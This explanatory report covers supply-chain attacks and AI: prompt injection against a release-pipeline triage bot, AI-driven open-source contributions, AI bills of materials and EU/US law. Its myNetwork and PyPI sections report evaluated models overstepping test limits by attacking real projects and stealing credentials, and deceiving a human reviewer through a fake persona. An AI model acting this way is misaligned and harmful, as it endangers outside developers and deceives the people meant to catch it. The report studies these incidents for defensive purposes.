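After the attacks, Nx and Cline both replaced their permanent npm tokens with short-lived ones, as LiteLLM later did on PyPI. Short-lived tokens would have prevented Cline's release of 17 February, because a token obtained two weeks earlier would have expired within minutes. An attacker whose code was running inside the nightly workflow could still have published while it ran, so Cline also stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials.

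Temporary tokens alone might not have stopped the attack on Nx. The attacker could start the real publishing workflow with a malicious script, and that script might have obtained a temporary token and published the packages itself. The packages would then have carried a valid attestation, and Nx would not have had the missing attestation that exposed the attack. Nx's second change therefore matters more. A person now has to approve each release with a second factor, which a script on GitHub's servers can't supply.

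Neither measure would have helped Anthropic, because the attacker bypassed its release process by using a credential that belonged to Cursor. Cursor has since restricted where its credentials work, which makes stolen ones harder to use.

### Keeping AI bots out of release pipelines

Nx and Cline made a similar mistake by passing a title written by a stranger to something that could act on it. Nx passed it to a shell, a mistake programmers can fix by supplying the title as a separate value, which the shell will then never run. There is no equally reliable fix for prompt injection, the attack that Cline allowed by passing the title to an AI model. A better-worded prompt might make the attack harder, but the dependable defence is to remove the model's access to tools that could do harm.

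Khan recommends letting a triage bot read files and use only the GitHub commands it needs, without a general shell or the ability to edit. An attacker could still trick such a bot into writing a foolish reply, but the bot could not install a package. Cline removed its triage bots altogether. It says any future automation will be read-only, and compares its old set-up to "giving every GitHub user shell access".

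Test releases also need their own package name and publisher account. With both in place, someone who took over Cline's nightly workflow could have attacked only people who had chosen test versions.

### What a coding agent inherits

A coding agent on a laptop runs with the developer's permissions, so it can open their other projects, use any account they are logged in to, and read keys stored in files. An editor extension gets much the same access. Developers accept this because an agent that has to ask for approval before every step is slow, and because it's hard to know beforehand which files a task will need.

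The shop could instead run its agent in a container (an isolated environment) that holds a copy of the project and a token that can only propose changes. It would also have to install packages there. In the Nx attack, the package manager started the malware, so a developer who had isolated only the AI tools would still have lost the keys on the rest of the machine. An extension that runs in the editor outside the container would also keep its access to the laptop.

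Strumpflohner advises developers to keep tokens and keys in a credential manager instead of plain text files. This works best if the manager requires the developer's approval before releasing a key, because a background script can also use an account that stays logged in.

Isolation also reduces what ends up in an agent's records. If the shop's agent never has access to the payment system's key, that key can't turn up a year later in storage that one supplier shares with another. Cursor now scans more of its internal data for secrets, but that protects only the keys the scanner detects.

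## AI agents as contributors to open-source projects

Attackers used stolen tokens to publish malicious versions of Nx and Cline. An attacker who persuades an open-source project to accept a malicious change doesn't need a token, because the project publishes the code itself.

### How projects decide whom to trust

Most open-source projects accept changes from strangers. On GitHub, a contributor edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, which shows the proposed changes. A maintainer, someone with the right to alter the official version, reviews the request and accepts or rejects it. curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, has merged changes from 1,465 people, according to its lead developer (Stenberg, 2026).

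Maintainers have never met most of their contributors. They judge the change itself, the contributor's earlier work, and whether the account seems to belong to a real person. They also consider comments from other users, such as reports from people who tested the change. A contributor with a long record may eventually get permission to merge code. This system can fail, as it did when "Jia Tan" gained control of xz by doing useful work for two years, but it used to make deception slow and laborious.

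An agent can write a patch, a detailed explanation and a supportive comment from a second account within minutes, but the maintainer still has to check whether any of it is true. Past work is also weaker evidence of a person's skill if an agent did it. According to Reuters (2026), some people in the technology industry treat GitHub activity as a sign of a job applicant's productivity. This gives even honest contributors a reason to send more changes than they can properly check.

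### The attempt on myNetwork

In July 2026, Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well the model could attack computers by having it retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network.

According to AISI's incident report, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. They had not specifically told the model to leave outside people and systems alone. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that faulty instructions in some runs also prohibited the intended route. This made the task very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the model's behaviour, because AISI saw similar actions in runs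 with the necessary instructions.

According to Constantin, Mythos 5 turned to GitHub after the permitted methods failed, because one of the simulated network's computers connected to the site. It looked for a project that this computer might download and chose myNetwork, a network scanner whose developer had nothing to do with the test. It then opened a pull request containing hidden malware. If the maintainer had accepted it, other users of myNetwork could have installed the malware too.

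Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed it. Demir had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to help with. After Demir posted a warning, the agent denied it and used a second account, in the name of an invented German engineer, to back up the denial. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." Demir asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check the code and then stood by the warning. The maintainer rejected the change.

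AISI noticed independently on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, reports that the agent in the run in question had still been pressing for approval when it used up its text allowance.

AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* reports that the malicious code ran briefly in an isolated container where a GitHub user was testing it, but took no credentials. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

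AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so the total is not a count of the projects attacked.

### The malicious package on PyPI

Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists this as a separate incident, and the two happened in different tests with different instructions.

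Anthropic ran the PyPI test in an environment built by the evaluation company Irregular. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the simulated company's files, Mythos 5 found setup instructions for new developers that named a Python package nobody had registered. It published malware under that name, as a slopsquatter would, though the name came from a document rather than a model's mistake.

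This incident caused real harm. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a scanner that a security company used to install new packages and check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's database. Such scanners need to run packages in isolation, without access to useful credentials.

PyPI's automated security systems removed the package. Anthropic discovered the incident only on 24 July, while reviewing 141,006 old test runs. It had started the review after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. Anthropic found two more incidents with other Claude models during the review, and a fourth later. By 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

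### Whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation

Anthropic at first considered the PyPI incident closer to an operational failure than a fault in the model, which had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that assessment after its researchers restarted the model from points in the original run and varied the evidence that the internet was real. Clearer evidence made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

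When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown the same computer output without the rest of the run, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

AISI researchers recreated the myNetwork run, paused it just before the malicious pull request and warned the model of the risks. According to Deutscher, the model appeared to convince itself that the target was simulated and went ahead. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

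In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in other companies' models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model attempted such attacks more often than its two predecessors.

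In all of these tests, a model was told to attack something and ran without the usual filters. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, which seems reasonable. But a criminal could deliberately give an agent the same goal. A maintainer who receives the pull request has the same work to do whatever the agent believes.

### curl's flood of vulnerability reports

Well-meant AI contributions take up far more of maintainers' time than attacks do. curl's experience is unusually well documented because Stenberg writes about it almost weekly. During 2025, people sent curl so many false, AI-written vulnerability reports that it closed its reward programme on 1 February 2026. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that after curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March, the junk had largely gone, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

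By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, reports that curl got about ten a day for several days in late October.

The better reports take longer to handle. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but if the report accurately describes a bug, they have the harder task of working out whether an attacker could use it. According to slides from Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the work takes hours to days per report, although fixing the bug is usually quick. Few reports include a fix. Maintainers also receive duplicate reports from different people running the same tools.

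Some opponents of AI advise maintainers to ignore such reports. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, replies that the reports are typically correct and that ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave users exposed.

curl instead changed its procedures. Since 26 October it has handled vulnerabilities of low and medium severity in public, as Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so outsiders can now help with most of the work. The drawback is that attackers can read about these flaws before a fixed version is available.

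A steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests led curl to add another rule, which limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. The limit applies to everyone, so its maintainers don't have to work out who used AI. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand what their agents wrote.

### Flaws that AI has found

All this work has made curl safer. In the eight to ten months up to May 2026, AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, and Stenberg estimated that a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. curl had published 188 CVEs in its history.

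The table compares four AI-assisted searches of curl. The June figures come from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the August ones from Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, and the November ones from Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Search in 2026 | Reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 |
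| Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, June | 22 issues | 1 |
| AISLE, August | 29 reports | 6 |
| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, November | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 |

AISLE's search began just after Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had found nothing more to report, so an empty result from one tool doesn't show that the code has no flaws.

The low confirmation rates make the tools look less useful than they are. Of the 45 claims in November, Stenberg classed 36 as ordinary bugs, which are often still worth fixing. Three were not bugs, and one came with a patch that would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix. A project that applied such patches without review could become less secure.

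In January 2026, OpenSSL, which many programs use to encrypt connections, fixed 12 vulnerabilities. AISLE had found all 12, and OpenSSL's developers used its proposed fixes for five. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the competing systems found 18 real flaws in open-source software and produced patches for 11.

curl has so far kept up with the repairs, at a cost to the people doing them. It brought version 8.23.0 forward by a few weeks, to 14 October, because of one rather serious flaw, and planned to fix 21 others in the same release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Ten days after that date it had 13 more confirmed vulnerabilities waiting. Stenberg described all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded. A library that one volunteer looks after in the evenings would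 probably fall behind much sooner, and attackers can run the same tools on it.

### Rules on AI contributions

Some projects ban or restrict AI-generated contributions. In April 2024 Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned contributions made with AI language tools, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. A month later NetBSD, an operating system, began to presume that AI-generated code is "tainted", meaning its copyright status is doubtful. Developers may add such code only with prior written approval from the project's core team.

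The Linux kernel project accepts AI-assisted code if a person reviews it and takes responsibility for it. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit a change. An agent may not add this line, and contributors should name the AI tool in a separate "Assisted-by" line.

Gentoo's ban covers contributions to Gentoo itself, not the software it distributes, so its users can still receive AI-assisted code through the Linux kernel. A ban spares reviewers some work if contributors respect it. But neither a ban nor a disclosure rule can stop someone who lies, and the agent in the myNetwork case was already posing as a human engineer. The kernel's rule at least establishes who has to answer questions about a change, if the name on the change is real.

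### What maintainers get in return

Maintainers usually give their code away but may gain paying customers, job offers or a reputation from it. Koren, Békés and colleagues argue in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) that AI agents weaken these rewards. If an agent chooses and installs a package, the user may never read its documentation, meet its developers or see an advertisement for the paid version.

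In their economic model, agents have two opposing effects. They make it cheaper to build software from existing packages, which also helps people who write new packages. But they reduce the direct contact with users from which maintainers earn a return, so fewer developers find it worthwhile to publish. If maintainers earn only through that contact, the second effect is larger. Open-source projects then become fewer and worse, and people are worse off overall even though each programmer is more productive.

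A frequent example is Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages. Its creator, Adam Wathan, said in January 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, while more people than ever used the toolkit. Most customers learned of the company's paid products from the documentation. However, those products included ready-made page designs, which AI can now produce, so some of the lost revenue may be due to competition from AI rather than fewer visitors.

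The model's bleak result also depends on how maintainers earn their living. Companies that need the Linux kernel pay many of its developers, and those companies still need it when an agent installs the software. Other people publish tools they wrote for their own use. The argument is strongest for small companies that give away a package and sell something to its users.

Koren and colleagues conclude that open source can't stay at its present scale under widespread AI use unless maintainers are paid very differently. AI companies could pay the projects their agents rely on. They already donate scans, and Stenberg has thanked Anthropic for one, but scans also give maintainers more reports to assess.

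## Bills of materials and legal duties for AI components

An AI bill of materials lists a product's models and datasets as well as its usual software components. In 2026 the G7 governments agreed on what one should contain. From December 2027, EU law will require an ordinary software bill of materials for many products.

### What the record contains

The two common formats are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both began as formats for ordinary software. In CycloneDX, a shortened entry for the shop's embedding model could look like this:

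```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "manual-search",
  "version": "<commit hash>",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/kitchen-ai/manual-search@<commit hash>",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "<hash of the weights>"}],
  "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
  "pedigree": {"ancestors": [
    {"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "<base model>"}
  ]},
  "modelCard": {
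    "modelParameters": {"datasets": [
      {"type": "dataset", "name": "<training data>"}
    ]},
    "quantitativeAnalysis": {"performanceMetrics": [
      {"type": "recall", "value": "0.91"}
    ]}
  }
}
```

The `purl` line is a standard identifier that scanners can look up. The `pedigree` part names the model the publisher built this one from. The last part identifies the training data and gives the share of test questions for which the model found the right passage (91%).

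SPDX gives each dataset its own entry and connects it to the model with a relationship such as "trainedOn". Under SPDX's *AI* profile, every AI package must have a concluded licence, the one the bill's author believes applies. The author can also record the declared licence, the one the publisher states. The two differ if, for example, somebody has modified a Llama model and labelled it with a licence that has no conditions. Fields for the type of model, its limitations and its energy use are optional, according to nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, so a valid record can contain very little.

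### The official minimum

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 minimum elements for an AI bill of materials in May. They fall into seven groups: the bill of materials itself, the system as a whole, its models, their datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. For each model, the elements include a hash, a licence, a description of how the developer trained it, and its lineage (the models it came from). For the system, they include the outside services that receive data.

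The list is voluntary. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests that following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the document to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

One likely addition is how much a system can do without human approval. The group considered this but left it out, partly because countries may regulate it differently. The entry would be useful for an agent, because a hijacked assistant that can issue refunds is more dangerous than one that only writes text.

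CISA's general list of July 2026 also applies to AI software but adds no fields for it and refers readers to the G7 document.

### The shop's own record

The shop can easily fill in the lines about its customer-support assistant as a whole, because it knows the name, the version and the route a question takes through the index and the gateway to the hosted model. The lines about the two models are harder to fill in.

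| Line | Embedding model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | kitchen-ai | the provider |
| Version | commit hash | name of a dated snapshot; unknown behind an alias |
| Hash | hash of the weights file | unknown |
| Base model | whatever the uploader states | unknown, unless the provider discloses it |
| Training data | often unknown | unknown, apart from a general summary |
| Licence | the one in the repository | the provider's terms of service |
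| Evaluations | the shop's search tests | the provider's results and the shop's own tests |

CISA asks a bill's author to distinguish between information they lack and information they are withholding. The shop doesn't know what the hosted model was trained on, so it writes "unknown". If the provider published its own bill, the honest entry would be "withheld". If the shop's bill identifies the model by an alias, the shop could add the date of its last regression test, so that staff know when the assistant last behaved as expected.

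The other components have different gaps.

| Component | What the shop can record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Packages and gateway | name, version and hash from the lock file | little |
| Documents in the index | version and hash of the frozen index | an agreed format for each document's author and source |
| Agent skill | author, and the hash of the shop's copy | an agreed format for what the instructions make the agent do |
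| Code from the coding agent | the shop's repository and commit | which lines the agent wrote, and any project it copied from |

The G7's dataset elements describe data used during a model's life, such as for training or evaluation. The shop's returns policy doesn't fit this description, because no model learned from it. The G7 mentions databases as possible parts of a system, so the shop can list the index as one item. This works for an index that doesn't change, but a list of the emails in a live mailbox would be out of date when the next email arrived.

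CISA lets a bill of materials leave out files that are not code. This keeps the list readable for most software, but a skill's bill of materials could leave out SKILL.md.

CISA advises listing copied code as a dependency, but the shop can do this only if it knows which project the agent copied from. CycloneDX also has a section on how a product was made, where the shop could name its coding agent. The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" line is more precise because it marks individual changes, but it is recorded in the project's history rather than in a bill of materials.

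### How complete real records are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) uses an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads, and to score how complete each bill is. The average score was 54.3 out of 100, and no bill scored above 68.7.

| Information | Share of bills that include it |
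|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

Every bill gets 20 points for the basic structure that the tool creates itself, which inflates the scores. But the tool probably also missed some information. No bill included the model's intended use, although many descriptions on Hugging Face have a section on it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may affect the results. The percentages therefore measure what one program could extract, and publishers may have documented more.

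A complete record can also be misleading. The fake Privacy Filter model had nearly the same description as OpenAI's original, so its bill of materials would probably have scored about as well.

Developers can do better with their own models. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that copies settings and test results from MLflow, a program for tracking training, and uses a language model to write the descriptive fields. The researchers rated 59% of 124 fields perfect and another 32% good. The copied fields were consistently perfect, but the language model sometimes invented information. An invented model limitation is worse than an empty field because readers have no reason to doubt it. The test covered only eight projects, all of which the researchers had connected to MLflow themselves.

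Tools for ordinary packages are older but still disagree. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that two popular tools, Syft and Trivy, listed dependencies with complete accuracy when they had lock files. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that every tool it tested was less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences. Both results can be true because lock files are a good source of package names and versions but a poor source of supplier and licence information.

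The tools also differ on whether to include packages that only developers need. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that in one npm project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program used and none of the 4,930 development packages. In two projects that used other package managers, Syft listed both kinds. Developers usually install Nx as a development package, so a company searching a bill that omitted development packages could have missed the hijacked versions even though the malware had run on its developers' machines.

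### The EU's dates after the Digital Omnibus

The two EU laws that matter most for AI components are the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which covers the security of digital products, and the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026. The only dates below that it changed are those for high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps decide whom to hire. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) lists the new dates.

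| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: information about general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| CRA: reporting attacks and serious incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |
| CRA: manufacturers' other duties | 11 December 2027 |

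### What manufacturers owe under the Cyber Resilience Act

The CRA applies to hardware and software products sold in the EU. An assistant that only answers questions on the shop's website would normally fall outside it. But if the shop sells a smart kettle under its own name, with an app that includes the assistant, the shop counts as the manufacturer of both the kettle and the app.

If the shop learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the app, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. For a severe security incident, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the full notification. The shop reports once, through a platform that has been live since September, according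 to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The report then goes to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to response teams in the countries where the product is on sale.

The remaining duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers will have to design products securely, fix vulnerabilities during a support period and keep a bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies. A manufacturer could therefore leave LiteLLM off the bill if the product included it only through an agent framework. CISA's voluntary list is stricter because it includes transitive dependencies. Authorities can ask for the bill, but the CRA doesn't require manufacturers to give it to customers.

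Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence, which means taking reasonable care that other people's components don't make the product insecure. The Commission's 2026 guidance explains how this duty applies to online services, according to Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Server software that the shop wrote for its app would probably count as part of the product, and a model hosted by another company would probably count as a component that needs due diligence. The guidance isn't binding, but the authorities are likely to rely on it, according to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

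The shop can check whether a package has known vulnerabilities and gets regular updates, but this works less well for models. Nguyen and colleagues found that the security problems developers discuss in AI projects are growing far faster than the number of CVE entries. They also cite research showing that a flaw can take up to 392 days to appear in official databases. A model with no entries may therefore have many known problems, and the shop would learn more by testing it.

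### Open-source projects under the Cyber Resilience Act

A volunteer who publishes a package without commercial purpose has no duties under the CRA. Charging for the package or making money through a connected platform changes that, but accepting ordinary donations doesn't, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains. Organisations that support open-source projects without selling them, which the law calls stewards, have lighter duties. They must report attacks and severe incidents only to the extent they take part in development, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).

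LiteLLM's October release, which came out less than six weeks after the reporting duties began, is a hard case. Malicious code in a product is the kind of incident the law treats as severe, and if the duty applied, LiteLLM's early warning was due by about 13:00 UTC on 22 October. But the malware was in the free version, so whether LiteLLM had to report depends on whether that version counts as part of its business in the EU.

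A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must report it to the component's maintainers. This could mean even more reports for overloaded projects such as curl, but the manufacturer must also share any fix it has written.

### What model providers owe under the AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on them. This information includes what the model can and can't do, its acceptable uses, its architecture and size, its licence, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers must keep the information up to date but may protect trade secrets.

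The shop could use this information to fill in several lines about its hosted model. But the law doesn't require providers to supply a hash or to give notice when they change the build behind an alias. Providers must also publish a summary of their training data. The summary describes the main sources, not each document, so it wouldn't help anyone find 250 poisoned web pages.

If an open-source model's weights and basic technical details are public, its provider doesn't have to prepare the information for companies that build on it, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. The provider must still publish the summary of training data. The shop's embedding model probably falls outside all these rules, because a model that only turns text into numbers is hardly general-purpose.

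Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing work that went into the original. Cursor says its own training of Composer 2 was well above that threshold. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, it would probably owe its business customers documentation. The law requires no such document for a lightly modified model, so customers using one may still find it hard to learn the model's origin.

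The rules for high-risk systems go further and will require companies that supply parts for such a system to agree in writing to give its provider the information and technical help needed to comply. These rules are delayed until December 2027, so builders of these systems must rely on ordinary contracts for now.

### Guidance and procurement in the United States

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) extends the agency's general advice on secure development to AI. It recommends that developers protect a model's weights and check training data for tampering before using it. It also recommends that companies building on someone else's model verify the model's origin and integrity, then scan and test it for malicious content. The advice is voluntary. It works well for model files downloaded from Hugging Face, but customers of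 a hosted model can't scan it because they never receive the files.

The government can also set conditions as a buyer. A 2022 policy required federal agencies to collect a form from software suppliers declaring that the suppliers followed basic secure-development practices. In January 2026 the White House's budget office withdrew that policy and let each agency decide what to ask for. Agencies can still request the form or a bill of materials. A December 2025 memo on political bias in AI directs agencies that buy language models to request documentation such as a model card. The House chairmen's proposal to bar Chinese models from federal contract work would depend on better records of base models than a model card has to contain.

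None of this gives a private company like the shop a right to information. The shop has to negotiate for it, and a small shop has little bargaining power with a large model provider.

### Whether companies use their lists

Critics object that companies compile bills of materials for auditors and then never look at them. CISA says that organisations with such bills can respond significantly faster to a new vulnerability, but its guidance names no organisation that did. The time lost by working without them is easier to document. In December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java logging library. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. Finding the library was only part of that work, so a good bill of materials would have saved only some of the time.

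After the October attack on LiteLLM, a company with an up-to-date bill of materials could have searched it for version 1.107.0, found the affected systems within minutes and replaced their credentials. A search that took days would have been too late, because the attacker began testing stolen credentials within hours. But a bill of materials from the previous release would have shown an older, harmless version. Many installations were probably in automated test builds or on developers' laptops, for which hardly anyone makes a bill of materials.

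Lists of models can help with other kinds of disruption. When the US government had Fable 5 withdrawn, companies needed to know which of their programs could send requests to it. The record of outside services that the G7 recommends for each system would have shown this if it included aliases and fallbacks. DoorDash was able to tell the House inquiry how many Chinese model families it ran and how long they would take to replace. It must have had some kind of inventory to do so, though not necessarily a formal bill of materials.

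Staff have a reason to ignore a list that produces false alarms, and most of the alarms a dependency scanner would raise about ClawHub's skills would be false. Suppliers can reduce this problem with a VEX document, a machine-readable statement that a product contains a vulnerable component but isn't affected, or that a fix is on the way. The customer has to trust the supplier's judgement but can deal with the confirmed problems first.

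The G7 group warns that a bill of materials is not enough unless companies connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. A company can test its bills of materials by timing how long its staff take to find every system that contains a particular component, such as LiteLLM 1.107.0.
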